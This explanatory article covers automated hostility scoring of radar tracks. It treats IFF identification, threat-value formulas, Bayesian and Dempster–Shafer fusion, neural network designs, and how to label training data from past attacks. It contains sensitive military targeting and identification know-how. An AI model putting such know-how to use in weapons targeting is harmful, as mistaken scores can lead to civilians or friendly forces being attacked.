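# Automated hostility assessment of tracked objects in military surveillance: errors and validation

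## What a hostility score is and who uses it

Armed forces watch over defended areas, the air and sea around something they want to protect, such as an air base, a harbour or a group of ships. Their radars show many objects at once, most of which usually have every right to be there. The crew on watch has to pick out the few that are coming to attack, often within minutes and with little information. A computerised surveillance system can do part of this work by giving each aircraft, ship or drone in the area a hostility score. The score is a number from 0 to 1 that the system's designers intend as the probability that the object is hostile.

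Militaries publish little about the systems they use, but one small research system is open enough for an outsider to check. *Hostile Intent Enumeration using Soft Computing Techniques* (Biswas and Nene, 2014) outlines the system, and *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (Biswas and Nene, 2015) describes its training and a trial in a simulation of a maritime radar screen. Biswas and Nene worked at the University of Allahabad and at India's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. Their program receives only the positions of the objects on the screen and returns one score per object.

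### From radar contact to response

*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes a decision aid for the crew of an air defence battery, a small group of weapons and sensors that guards a few places on the ground. The crew has to deal with, for example, an echo that a search radar picks up 150 kilometres away. The design uses rules and formulas rather than a neural network, but it shows the steps of threat evaluation well.

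A single radar echo gives an object's position at one moment. According to Roux and van Vuuren, a long-range radar typically refreshes every ten seconds and measures distance to within 100 to 500 metres, while a short-range one refreshes at least once a second and measures distance to within 5 to 20 metres. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels 2.5 kilometres between updates from the long-range radar. Software therefore has to work out which echoes belong to the same object and merge the reports of several sensors. The result is a track, the record of one object's successive positions and attributes. Sensors provide some of these attributes, such as altitude, speed and course, while others, such as the distance to a particular bridge, require further calculation.

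An officer whom Roux and van Vuuren call the air picture manager oversees the tracks. Each track is then given an identity, which states whose side the object belongs to, and after that a threat value, which ranks how dangerous the object is to each defended place. The fire control officer reads the threat values and decides which aircraft to engage. Instead of firing, the crew may call the aircraft on the radio or ask for a fighter to go and look. American doctrine separates the authority to assign an identity, to prepare an engagement and to fire, and an officer may hold one of these without the others.

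A system can assign a hostility score as soon as it has a track. In Biswas and Nene's 2015 design, the network scores every object, and defensive measures follow if one shows "alarming hostility". The design has no intermediate step for identity or threat value and names no officer to read the score. This is deliberate, because Biswas and Nene regard human supervision as a source of error and want to automate the whole judgement. They contrast their approach with a Lockheed Martin maritime surveillance tool that produces no score. Its operator picks a template, such as one for speed violations, and then decides what to make of the vessels the software highlights as matches.

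In a battery like Roux and van Vuuren's, at least two people would have a use for the score, for different purposes. The air picture manager needs to know whose aircraft it is, and could take a score of 0.9 as a reason to look harder at an unidentified track. The fire control officer needs to know what the aircraft is about to do, to what, and how soon, and could take the same score as a reason to get a weapon ready. A single number can't measure both, so the designers have to decide which one it measures.

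### Networks, training and errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Biswas and Nene use the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any sum x into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. The output would therefore look like a probability even if the network had learned nothing.

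Training sets the network's weights. In supervised training, somebody first collects examples with known answers. For Biswas and Nene, an example is the positions of all objects at one moment of a past attack, with a label of 1 for each hostile object and 0 for each of the others. A program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with these labels and changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Unsupervised training works without labels. Biswas and Nene planned in 2014 to use it for a different task, telling the objects on the screen apart. The scores come from supervised training, so the network will reproduce whatever the person who wrote the labels understood by "hostile".

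The crew or the designer sets a threshold, and any object that scores above it sets off an alarm. The two possible errors are a false alarm, when a neutral or friendly object scores above the threshold, and a miss, when a hostile object scores below it. With the threshold at 0.7, a neutral airliner at 0.8 is a false alarm and an attacker at 0.6 is a miss. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches the attacker, but the airliner still sets off the alarm, and other harmless traffic may now do so too. Biswas and Nene define neither error and don't say how high a score must be to count as alarming.

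### Identity and what IFF can prove

The battery's screen might show three aircraft. The first is an enemy transport flying home after delivering its load. The second is an unarmed airliner that has strayed off its route and towards the defended area. The third is a friendly jet returning to base with a failed transponder, the radio device that would normally identify it.

American pilots and controllers use a fixed vocabulary for identity, listed in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024) by ALSSA, the centre that writes manuals common to the US armed services. A contact of unknown identity is a "bogey". "Friendly" and "neutral" both require positive identification, and "neutral" covers craft whose characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality show that they neither support nor oppose friendly forces. A "bandit" is a positively identified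 enemy, but the word carries no permission to shoot. A "hostile" is an enemy that the crew is cleared to fire on under the rules in force. ALSSA warns that "hostile" has another meaning on the data links that units use to share their tracks. NATO track labels also include "suspect", for a track whose behaviour, origin or other characteristics make it potentially hostile. A designer who promises the probability that an object is "hostile" could therefore be using any of several official meanings, one of which depends partly on the defender's own orders.

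IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is the best-known way of establishing identity. Britain and Germany both introduced it early in the Second World War, because friendly and enemy aircraft looked the same on radar. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a coded radio signal. The aircraft's transponder sends a code back, and the equipment matches this reply to the radar echo. In the simpler modes, the reply is the aircraft's altitude or a four-digit number, which civil air traffic control also uses. These replies are useful but are weak evidence of allegiance. The secure military modes add cryptography. In Mode 4, the interrogator sends an encrypted code, which the transponder processes using the setting the crew has entered for the day. It replies only if the result matches. Many NATO countries have been replacing Mode 4 with Mode 5 since about 2016.

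A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. Friendly aircraft with a broken or wrongly set transponder also fail to reply, as do light civil aircraft that carry no transponder. Transponders are also designed to ignore some queries, because an enemy could otherwise locate an aircraft by sending one. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy aircraft, most of the silent ones can be friendly. For example, if 200 friendly and two enemy aircraft are flying, and one in fifty of the friendly aircraft has a transponder fault, six aircraft stay silent and four of them are friendly.

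The crew has to judge how to label the silent track. Roux and van Vuuren describe rules for a conventional war under which an aircraft may count as "unknown or hostile" if it responds wrongly to an IFF challenge, bears no insignia or drops flares. The choice between those two words matters a great deal for the friendly jet. There are other ways to identify it, though. ALSSA's checklist for confirming a friendly aircraft includes a position report over a data link, a secure voice call that matches the radar track, a challenge and reply, and flying where the airspace orders say friendly aircraft should fly.

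Aircraft can also be identified by whether they fly where they should, which is a different kind of evidence from a coded reply. American doctrine calls this procedural identification. A crew may assume that an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the rules of the airspace, and hostile if it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it another way. An airliner that has merely strayed off course may therefore be taken for an enemy. Some weapon systems, including Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, can assign identities automatically, which saves time when the sky is crowded but results in some mistaken identities.

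The evidence is better for the enemy transport. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire, points out that long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from takeoff. A track that begins at an enemy airfield is strong evidence of whose aircraft it is, but much weaker evidence of its mission.

### Intent, threat value and the law

Intent is what the people controlling an object mean to do with it. Sensors don't measure intent, so the crew infers it from behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit several intentions. For example, the friendly jet may fly fast and straight at the air base to land there, and an enemy bomber may do the same to bomb it.

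A threat value combines intent with capability, or at least with signs of them. Roux and van Vuuren assign a value between 0 and 1 to every pair of one aircraft and one defended place. They propose several ways to calculate it, for example from the time the aircraft would need to get there. Another uses the angle between the aircraft's course and the direction of the place. The value is the cosine of that angle, so an aircraft that heads straight for the place gets 1, and one that flies away from it gets 0. To combine the values for several places, the system weights each by its priority:

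T<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> V<sub>k</sub> T<sub>jk</sub>

Here T<sub>jk</sub> is the threat value of aircraft j for place k, and the priorities V<sub>k</sub> add up to 1. Suppose the battery guards an air base with priority 0.7 and a bridge with priority 0.3. The friendly jet flies straight at the base, so its threat value for the base is 1. Its course is 60 degrees off the direction of the bridge, so its threat value for the bridge is 0.5. Its combined threat value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

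This sum does not depend on who is flying the jet. Roux and van Vuuren mean the formula for enemy aircraft, so the jet should never receive a value. It gets its 0.85 only if somebody has already mistaken it for an enemy, and the high value then seems to confirm the mistake. The 0.85 is not a probability and only places the jet above an aircraft with 0.4 in the queue for attention. Roux and van Vuuren also propose a model that estimates the probability that an aircraft will attack or destroy a given place, but that model needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and doctrine, which is hard to get. The probabilities of attack and destruction can also differ, because a badly armed aircraft may be certain to attack a place but unlikely to destroy it.

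The enemy transport is at the other end of the scale. Roux and van Vuuren leave transports out of their calculations because they pose no direct threat to the defended places. The airliner is also unarmed, but an aircraft of that size could do great damage if someone deliberately flew it into a building, so its capability depends partly on who is flying it.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when military personnel may use force. Under American rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or others under their protection, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against them. A commander may respond to either in self-defence, but the response has to be proportionate, and the commander should try to calm the situation first if there is time.

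In law, hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, which is much narrower than a wish to do harm. The crew of the enemy transport may well hope to bring back fresh troops tomorrow, but an empty transport flying home threatens no imminent force. In open war, the rules may still permit a crew to shoot it down simply because it belongs to the enemy. The transport has an enemy identity but no threat value and no hostile intent in the legal sense, so it is far from obvious what its hostility score should be.

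### Two definitions of hostility

In 2014, Biswas and Nene defined hostility as the probability that an object will act in interests that conflict with the observer's. In 2015, they defined it as the probability that the object will commit an act of hostility "in the immediate future". They don't comment on the change, but the two definitions mean different things. The table shows what each definition implies for the three aircraft, for somebody who knows all the facts.

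| Aircraft | True identity | What its crew intends | Hostility, 2014 definition | Hostility, 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy transport flying home | Enemy | To land and reload | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Airliner off course | Neutral | To reach its destination | Depends on the reading | Near 0 |
| Friendly jet, dead transponder | Friendly | To land at its base | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The two definitions differ most clearly on the transport. It should score close to 1 under the 2014 definition, because nearly everything it does serves the enemy's war, but close to 0 under the 2015 definition, because it is not about to attack anything. A network score of 0.1 would therefore be wrong under the first definition and right under the second. The 2014 definition gives no firm result for the airliner. Its crew wants nothing that the defender would object to, but the flight occupies a fighter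 and may close an airfield, which one could call a conflict of interests. The friendly jet should score low under either definition, but the evidence on the screen resembles that of an attacker, and changing the definition would not fix this.

Biswas and Nene also describe a 2012 patent by Jeffrey Nickerson and Toshihiko Matsuka for detecting hostile intent from movement patterns. It uses a third definition, in which the probability of hostility is the probability that a suspect will attack, abduct, sabotage or steal a given target or something inside it. This is narrower than the 2014 wording and in one respect better than both other definitions, since it names the acts that count and ties them to a target, but it still sets no time limit.

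The 2015 definition refers to "the immediate future" without saying how long that is, and the labels depend on that length. Suppose a radar follows a boat for an hour before it rams a tanker, and makes one record every ten seconds, for a total of 360. If "immediate" means five minutes, the last 30 records are labelled 1 and the other 330 are labelled 0. If it means an hour, all 360 are labelled 1. A score of 0.9 forty minutes before the collision would then be a false prediction under the five-minute limit but an excellent early warning under the one-hour limit. Biswas and Nene give no rule for when a label should change, and in their example table one object goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 in successive records.

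Validating a system means comparing its scores with what the objects then did. This requires a definition of hostility that states which acts count, what they must threaten and within what time. For example, a score could be defined as the probability that the object will fire on, ram or board anything inside the defended area within ten minutes. Ten minutes after each score, an observer can record a yes or a no. Under the 2014 definition, a low score can never be confirmed, because a ship that has behaved well for a year may still act against the observer's interests the next year.

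The right prediction horizon depends on who uses the score. A ten-minute warning is of little use to a harbour master who needs an hour to move ships out of the way. A crew facing a missile has to decide within seconds. A system that serves both would need two scores, each with its own labels and test.

Even with a precise definition, some scores can't be checked. If the battery shoots down an aircraft two minutes after the system scores it 0.9, nobody learns what the aircraft would have done in the remaining eight minutes. The crew's decision to fire does not make the score correct, and a tester who counts it as a success is measuring whether the system persuaded the crew.

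## How the score is calculated from tracks

Once the designers have decided what the score should mean, they need a way to calculate it from a track. Some methods use formulas and tables that experts write in advance, while a neural network gets most of its parameters from recorded examples. Other methods lie in between. They all produce a value between 0 and 1, but its meaning depends on the method.

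### Fixed formulas

The simplest part of Roux and van Vuuren's design flags an aircraft for the operator when it enters a prohibited zone, starts jamming, or deviates too far from its own average speed. The designer has to choose how large a deviation triggers a flag. Each flag is either on or off, with no score, so an operator with six flagged aircraft still doesn't know which to look at first.

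The formulas rank the aircraft by threat. Some use course and time, and one uses the pass distance, which is how near the aircraft will come to the defended place if it keeps its present course. The designer chooses how to convert metres or seconds into a threat value between 0 and 1, for example by assigning 0.9 to a pass distance of 500 metres, and none of these values is a probability.

Nickerson and Matsuka wanted an actual probability. Their patent, Stevens Institute of Technology's *Detection of hostile intent from movement patterns*, combines two measurements of a track. One compares the suspect's distance to the target with its distance to other places it might be heading for. The other is the movement inefficiency index:

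I = path travelled / straight-line distance

To calculate the index, the computer draws a circle around the suspect's current position and looks back along the track to the point where the suspect entered that circle. The straight-line distance from that point to the current position is the radius of the circle. An index of 1 means that the suspect came straight from the entry point, and a higher index means that it took a detour.

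The patent works through an example, which could be a boat near an oil rig. The rig is at (0, 0) and the boat at (150, −250), in metres, so the boat is √(150² + 250²) ≈ 292 metres from the rig. It might also be heading for a pier at (−300, 0) or another at (400, 0), which are about 515 and 354 metres away. Dividing 292 by each of these gives about 0.57 and 0.82. Both are below 1, so the boat is nearer to the rig than to either pier. A little further along, the boat has travelled 300 metres since it entered a circle with a radius of 200 metres, which gives an index of 1.5. For a circle with a radius of 350 metres, the path is 455 metres and the index 1.3. The computer keeps the higher index, 1.5, and looks up the probability of hostility in a table:

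| Inefficiency index | Target is the nearest destination | Another destination is nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Below 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The designer has to supply the target, the possible destinations, the sizes of the circles and the limits of 1.1 and 1.4. The probabilities come from experiments in which volunteers, randomly assigned to an attack group or a control group, move towards a target. Biswas and Nene overlook these experiments when they call the patent "purely analytical". They object more convincingly that it builds in preconceived notions of how hostile objects behave. Under the patent, an attacker who drives straight at the rig has an index close to 1 and scores 0.01, while a fishing boat that circles over a shoal beside the rig scores 0.99. By contrast, Roux and van Vuuren's course formula gives the highest possible value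 to an aircraft heading straight at the rig.

An experiment reported in 2006 by Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson, in *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, helps to explain these results. They asked 25 graduate students to draw routes on paper from a starting point to one of three circles. The students drew some routes as they normally would, and for others they were told to hide which circle was their target and to "be creative". The normal routes were mostly direct, while the secretive ones wandered and, in three of the four layouts, tended to begin by moving away from the target. Neither instruction mentioned an attack, so the drawings show how open movement differs from concealed movement, not how harmless movement differs from hostile movement. Jian and colleagues also found some of the secretive routes blatantly suspicious and expected that practice would make deception harder to detect.

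### Bayesian networks

In *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's defence research agency, Hammond (2017) points out that many combat systems rely on if-then rules. These rules need yes-or-no inputs, which uncertain sensor data often can't provide. A Bayesian network uses probabilities instead. It is a diagram of statements joined by arrows, with a table for each statement that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it.

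Hammond's smallest example has three statements about a target near a warship: it is capable of doing damage, it has hostile intent, and it is a threat. The probability of capability is 0.9. The probability of hostile intent is 0.7 if the target is capable and 0.2 if it is not. A capable target with hostile intent is certainly a threat, a capable one without it is a threat with probability 0.1, and an incapable one with hostile intent is a threat with probability 0.2. A target with neither is no threat. Adding up the four cases gives the overall probability of a threat:

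0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661

Hammond supplies all seven probabilities by hand. The score of 0.661 applies before anyone has observed anything about the target. If the crew learns that the target is capable, the same tables give 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and if the crew learns that it is not, the result is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The network can therefore use whatever evidence has arrived so far, and an analyst can trace each change in the score to an entry in a table. A realistic network would link hostile intent to signs that a crew can observe. Hammond lists several, including an active fire control radar, the reply to an IFF query, recent manoeuvres and the political climate. Someone still has to estimate how often each sign accompanies hostile intent, by counting past cases or by guessing.

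Armed forces already use Bayesian calculations to establish identity. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, describes the standard military method, which runs in airborne reconnaissance systems and in naval and ground-based air defences. NATO set it out in *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), which a newer edition has since replaced. The method needs four sets of numbers from experts:

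- how likely each sensor or other source is to give a certain report about a certain type of object
- how those types of object correspond to common classes, such as own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned
- the force mix, which is the share of each class that the defender expects in the area
- the loss table, which states how bad it would be to give an object of one class the label of another

In the earlier example of the friendly jet with the dead transponder, there are 200 friendly and two enemy aircraft, and silence has a probability of 0.02 for a friendly aircraft and 1 for an enemy. The software multiplies the number of aircraft on each side by these probabilities, which gives 4 for friendly and 2 for enemy, so the probability that the silent aircraft is an enemy is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the aircraft is also outside the lane for returning flights, as 10% of friendly and 80% of enemy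 aircraft would be, the products become 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the probability rises to 1.6/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.8.

The second multiplication is valid only if a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is no more likely than any other to leave the lane. But an electrical failure could knock out both the transponder and the navigation equipment. The software would then count one fault as two independent signs of an enemy, and the 0.8 would be too high.

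For each possible label, the software multiplies the probability of every class by the loss from giving that label to that class, then adds the results. It proposes the label with the lowest total, which may not match the most probable class. Suppose the loss is 100 for calling a friendly aircraft "hostile" or an enemy "friend", and zero for a correct label. Calling an aircraft "suspect" has a loss of 5 if it is friendly and 15 if it is an enemy. If the probability that the aircraft is an enemy is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for "hostile", 0.8 × 100 = 80 for "friend", and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 for "suspect", so the software proposes "suspect".

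Bodenmüller provides for different loss tables in peacetime and in times of tension. If the table for times of tension raises the loss for labelling an enemy "suspect" from 15 to 40, the expected loss of that label becomes 33, and the software proposes "hostile" even though the evidence about the aircraft hasn't changed. A hostility score should therefore be calculated from the probabilities rather than the label, because the label also reflects how worried the defender is.

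Even the probabilities concern only whose side an object is on, so the enemy transport flying home would rightly get a high one. For ships, Bodenmüller proposes using the Automatic Identification System, the radio broadcasts ships use to avoid collisions. Three digits of a ship's broadcast number identify its country of registration, and a list gives that country's allegiance. Crews can easily fake the broadcast, and a merchant ship's flag is weak evidence of what the people on board intend.

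### Evidence theory and the ALFA project

A Bayesian network requires a definite probability for every entry, even when the expert has only a rough idea. Dempster–Shafer theory, or evidence theory, lets an expert leave part of the belief uncommitted. Suppose a naval officer thinks there is a 70% to 90% chance that a target with an active fire control radar will launch a weapon. Hammond represents this as 0.7 for a launch, 0.1 for no launch and 0.2 for "either". These amounts, called masses, add up to 1.

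In *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues built a network of such statements to estimate threat from evidence about intent and capability. Hammond adapted their software for warships. To reach a decision, the method turns the masses back into ordinary probabilities by dividing the uncommitted part equally between the possible outcomes. The officer's 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.8 for a launch and 0.2 for none. An officer certain that the probability was exactly 80% would get the same result, so the final number doesn't indicate how rough the estimate was.

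*Automatic threat evaluation for border security and surveillance*, by Van den Broek, van der Velde and colleagues, describes how the European ALFA project's system turns tracks into a suspect probability and a separate uncertainty value. ALFA uses radars, cameras and radio receivers to track small aircraft, helicopters and drones that fly low near the Strait of Gibraltar, where smugglers bring drugs from Morocco to Spain and Portugal.

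The project had little historical data, so the calculation relies almost entirely on expert judgment. For each indicator, such as the distance to a restricted area, an expert draws a curve on a screen by dragging points. The curve shows how much mass goes to "suspect" at each distance, and the rest goes to "unknown". None goes to "non-suspect", because being far from the restricted area doesn't show that a drone is innocent. Some curves depend on the type of object. Suppose a certain altitude gives "suspect" a mass of 0.2 for a helicopter and 0.8 for a drone. If the classifier gives a 70% chance that the object is a helicopter and a 30% chance that it is a drone, the indicator assigns "suspect" a mass of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

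Van den Broek and colleagues found hardly any useful signs of innocence apart from a registered flight. With only suspicious indicators, almost every object would eventually look suspicious, so they add a constant amount of "non-suspect" mass for every object. This amount serves much the same purpose as the force mix in the NATO method, and the experts have to choose it too.

Suppose the distance indicator gives a drone 0.6 for suspect and 0.4 for unknown, and the constant indicator gives 0.5 for non-suspect and 0.5 for unknown. ALFA combines them using a rule by Ronald Yager:

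- Suspect: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Non-suspect: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- Unknown: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50

The last product, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, is the conflict between the two indicators. Yager's rule adds it to "unknown", so disagreement makes the result less certain. Arthur Dempster's older rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which would give about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. Under both rules, "suspect" makes up 60% of the mass not assigned to "unknown", but "unknown" holds 50% of the total under Yager's rule and 29% under Dempster's.

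The operator sees the result as a bar. Its colour shifts from green to red as the balance moves from non-suspect to suspect, and its width shows how much mass is committed. Operators can act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is great or when they have plenty of patrols to send. Van den Broek and colleagues acknowledge that the approach's operational benefit still needs to be proven.

They overstated one of their reasons for rejecting Bayesian methods, which was that an indicator can't show a lack of information. If a certain altitude is equally common among smugglers and other pilots, it leaves the Bayesian probability unchanged, as it should. The real weakness is that a probability of 0.5 can mean either that nothing is known or that a lot of evidence balances out.

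ALFA's second number solves only part of this problem. If one indicator gives 0.9 for suspect and another gives 0.9 for non-suspect, with the remainder unknown in both cases, Yager's rule gives 0.09 for suspect, 0.09 for non-suspect and 0.82 for unknown. Two weak indicators, one with 0.1 for suspect and the other with 0.1 for non-suspect, give the same three numbers. Strong contradictory evidence may mean that a sensor is faulty, while weak evidence calls for a closer look at the object. The operator can distinguish these situations only from the separate bars that ALFA shows for each indicator.

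Combining evidence can also produce a badly wrong score when there are more than two classes. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, explains this using Lotfi Zadeh's example of two doctors who disagree on a diagnosis. The same problem can occur with a track. Suppose one sensor gives 99% for friendly and 1% for hostile, while another gives 99% for neutral and 1% for hostile. The first sensor gives 0% for neutral and the second gives 0% for friendly, so hostile is the only class left. Both Dempster's rule and Bayesian multiplication therefore make hostile 100% certain, although each sensor gave it only 1%.

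Farrell uses a variant of evidence theory that doesn't scale the remaining probability up to 100%. It assigns 0.01% to hostile and 99.99% to "none of the above", which would warn the crew that something doesn't fit. ALFA avoids the problem by having only two classes. A simpler precaution is never to give any class a probability of zero. If each sensor gives 98% to its most likely class and 1% to each of the others, Bayesian multiplication with equal starting probabilities gives hostile only about 0.5%.

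All these methods assume that each piece of evidence belongs to the right track. Farrell considers an enemy ship and a civilian ship whose tracks cross, so that the radar can no longer tell them apart. Software that still gives each track a single identity may assign the enemy's score to the civilian ship. Farrell's method instead records that either track could be either ship until new evidence arrives. If a photograph then shows that one is the civilian ship, the other must be the enemy.

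### The Biswas and Nene network

In the methods described so far, a person decides which features of a track matter. Biswas and Nene instead train a model on the coordinates, and it can learn any pattern in them that separates the hostile objects from the others.

The network for a scene with N objects has 2N inputs, an x and a y coordinate for each object. It has N outputs, one score per object. With five objects, ten numbers go in and five scores come out. Between them is a layer of hidden units, whose values are neither inputs nor scores. In symbols:

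h = σ(Ax + b)

s = σ(Ch + d)

Here x is the list of coordinates, h the values of the hidden units and s the list of scores. σ is the logistic function, applied to each number separately. Training sets the weights in A and C and the constants in b and d. With ten hidden units, for example, a network for five objects would have 110 adjustable numbers in the first step and 55 in the second, or 165 in total, compared with six in the patent's table.

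Each score depends on the positions of all the objects, so the network can in principle respond to a group of boats closing in on a tanker. The patent's formula can't do this because it scores each suspect separately. The network's scores don't have to add up to 1, so several objects can score high at once.

People still have to supply the labels and choose the inputs and the number of hidden units. The output is a number fitted to those labels, and it may not match the share of such objects that turn out to be hostile. An analyst cannot look up the reason for a score in the weights, as they could in Hammond's tables, because no single weight represents a quantity such as speed or distance.

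The network also has no input for the location of the defended place. If the training attacks all took place around one harbour, the weights can reflect that harbour's position. At another harbour, the same coordinates would mean something else. Designers could reduce this problem by measuring all positions relative to the defended place.

In 2014, Biswas and Nene planned a single network with enough inputs for the largest number of objects expected. By 2015, they had a separate network for each number of objects. Each network needs its own training data, and the system has to switch networks when the number of objects changes. If a sixth boat enters an area with five, the system switches to a different network, and the scores of the first five boats could jump even though their behavior hasn't changed.

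Each object also occupies a fixed pair of inputs with its own weights. If the attacker was object 1 in most of the training scenes, the network could learn to give object 1 a high score wherever it is. To prevent this, Biswas and Nene train the network on every ordering of the objects, with the labels reordered to match. N objects can be ordered in N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 ways, so M scenes become M × N! training rows. For instance, two scenes of two objects become 2 × 2 = 4 rows. Biswas and Nene's own small example mistakenly gives 8 rows where the formula gives 4.

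Their data contain 494 scenes of five objects, which become 494 × 120 = 59,280 rows. With more objects, the number soon becomes unmanageable:

| Objects in each scene | Possible orders | Rows from 494 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 988 |
| 5 | 120 | 59,280 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 19,918,080 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,792,627,200 |

A busy port can easily put more than ten vessels on the screen. The reordering also adds no new situations, so the 59,280 rows still describe 494 scenes. This matters a great deal to anyone setting rows aside for testing.

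In the 2014 design, the system retrains itself during use when an object it had not highlighted commits a hostile act. It does not retrain when an object it highlighted turns out to be harmless. A network that corrects only its misses is likely to give higher and higher scores, and so more false alarms.

### What a snapshot leaves out

The network in the 2015 paper receives only the vessels' positions at a single moment, which contain no information about movement, although the paper's title refers to "movement pattern analysis". A boat two kilometres from a tanker therefore gets the same score whether it is heading for the tanker at 15 metres a second or leaving at the same speed, as long as all the vessels are in the same places. The network also cannot distinguish a boat that has circled the tanker for an hour from one that has just come out of port.

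Biswas and Nene mention that speed and direction could be added as inputs. This would double the number of inputs from 2N to 4N. It would also separate the two boats, if the measurements were accurate enough. Suppose a long-range radar that updates every ten seconds typically gets each position wrong by 100 metres along the boat's course. If the errors are independent, the distance between two successive positions is typically off by about 141 metres, and the speed by 14 metres a second. That is almost the whole speed of the boat, but only a small part of the speed of a jet flying at 250 metres a second. Tracking software gets better estimates by smoothing over many updates, but this makes it slower to react to a sudden turn.

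Current speed and direction still leave out the history of the track. A recurrent network can include it. The network keeps a list of numbers for each track as a memory and updates it with every new radar report:

h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the new report, h<sub>t−1</sub> the memory before it and h<sub>t</sub> the memory after it. The network calculates the score from the latest memory. Training determines the function f, and therefore what the memory retains. The memory might hold something like the patent's inefficiency index if detours distinguish attackers in the training data. Reports don't always arrive at regular intervals, so the inputs should include the time since the last one. Crossing tracks are a greater danger for this design than for a snapshot network, because if the tracking software swaps two ships, the network combines each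 ship's new reports with the other's memory.

The reordering problem has a neat solution too. An order-independent network processes every object with the same function and adds up the results:

s<sub>i</sub> = g(x<sub>i</sub>, f(x<sub>1</sub>) + f(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f(x<sub>N</sub>))

The score of object i depends on its own data and on the sum of f over all objects in the scene. The order of the objects doesn't affect the sum. If f gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for three boats, the total is 1.0 in any order. In practice, f produces a list of numbers instead of one, so the sum can carry more information about the scene. The network doesn't need reordered copies of each scene for training, so 494 scenes remain 494 training examples. It also accepts any number of objects, because each additional boat adds another term to the sum. Its performance in scenes more crowded than those it was trained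 on would still need to be checked.

A plain sum gives every object the same standing, although a boat's relation to the tanker may matter much more than its relation to a distant trawler. An attention-based network calculates how much weight each object should have when it scores another. It first gives every pair of objects a relevance r, and then turns these values into weights that add up to 1:

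a<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>r<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>r<sub>ik</sub></sup>

Suppose that for one speedboat, the tanker has a relevance of 2 and each of two trawlers has 0. The tanker then gets a weight of about 0.79, and each trawler about 0.11. The network averages the information about the three vessels using these weights and combines the result with the speedboat's own data. Training sets the function that produces the relevance values, so designers don't have to specify that tankers are important. Attention can also be applied across time, for example by giving more weight to the moment a boat turned than to the half hour it spent on a steady course. The order in which objects are listed doesn't affect the calculation unless the designer adds list position as an input.

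Designers can combine these methods, for example by using a recurrent network for each track and attention between the tracks. The combined network can handle any number of objects and use their speed, heading and history. But it has to learn from whole tracks, which are much scarcer than snapshots. Five boats recorded over 494 successive radar updates provide 494 scenes for a snapshot network, but only five tracks for a recurrent one.

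## Getting training data from past attacks

A network that scores tracks needs recordings of real attackers, but these are scarce. Most harbours and air bases have never been attacked, and those that have may not have kept the radar data. Biswas and Nene address the problem in one sentence, suggesting "analysing previous events of hostility sustained". That analysis requires a series of decisions, most of which change what the network learns.

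### From an attack to a set of labels

Analysts first choose the hostile episodes and recover the sensor logs. They need the tracks as the surveillance system had them at the time, errors included, because tracks cleaned up afterwards are smoother than anything the network will receive in use. They also have to align the sensors' clocks, because a 30-second error in one clock makes a boat moving at 15 metres a second appear 450 metres out of place.

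Next the analysts decide which objects were hostile, and from what moment. Suppose a radar recorded eight vessels in a harbour every ten seconds from 10:00 to 10:50. If the designers again define a vessel as hostile when it fires on, rams or boards anything within the next ten minutes, the analysts can label every record up to 10:40. They use the last ten minutes of the log only to work out the labels for earlier records.

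| Vessel | What happened | Label | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | Rammed a tanker at 10:40 | 0 until 10:30, then 1 | High, if it was deliberate |
| Boat B | Ran at the tanker until a patrol sank it at 10:36 | 0 until 10:26, then unknown | Depends on the wreck |
| Boat C | Ran at the tanker, turned away at 10:33 | 0 throughout | High |
| Five fishing boats | Went on fishing | 0 throughout | High |

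With this definition, the analysts can assign most of the labels just from the time of each entry. Boat A gets a 0 for the first half hour, even if its crew meant to attack all along. Only 60 of the roughly 1,900 entries are certain to get a 1.

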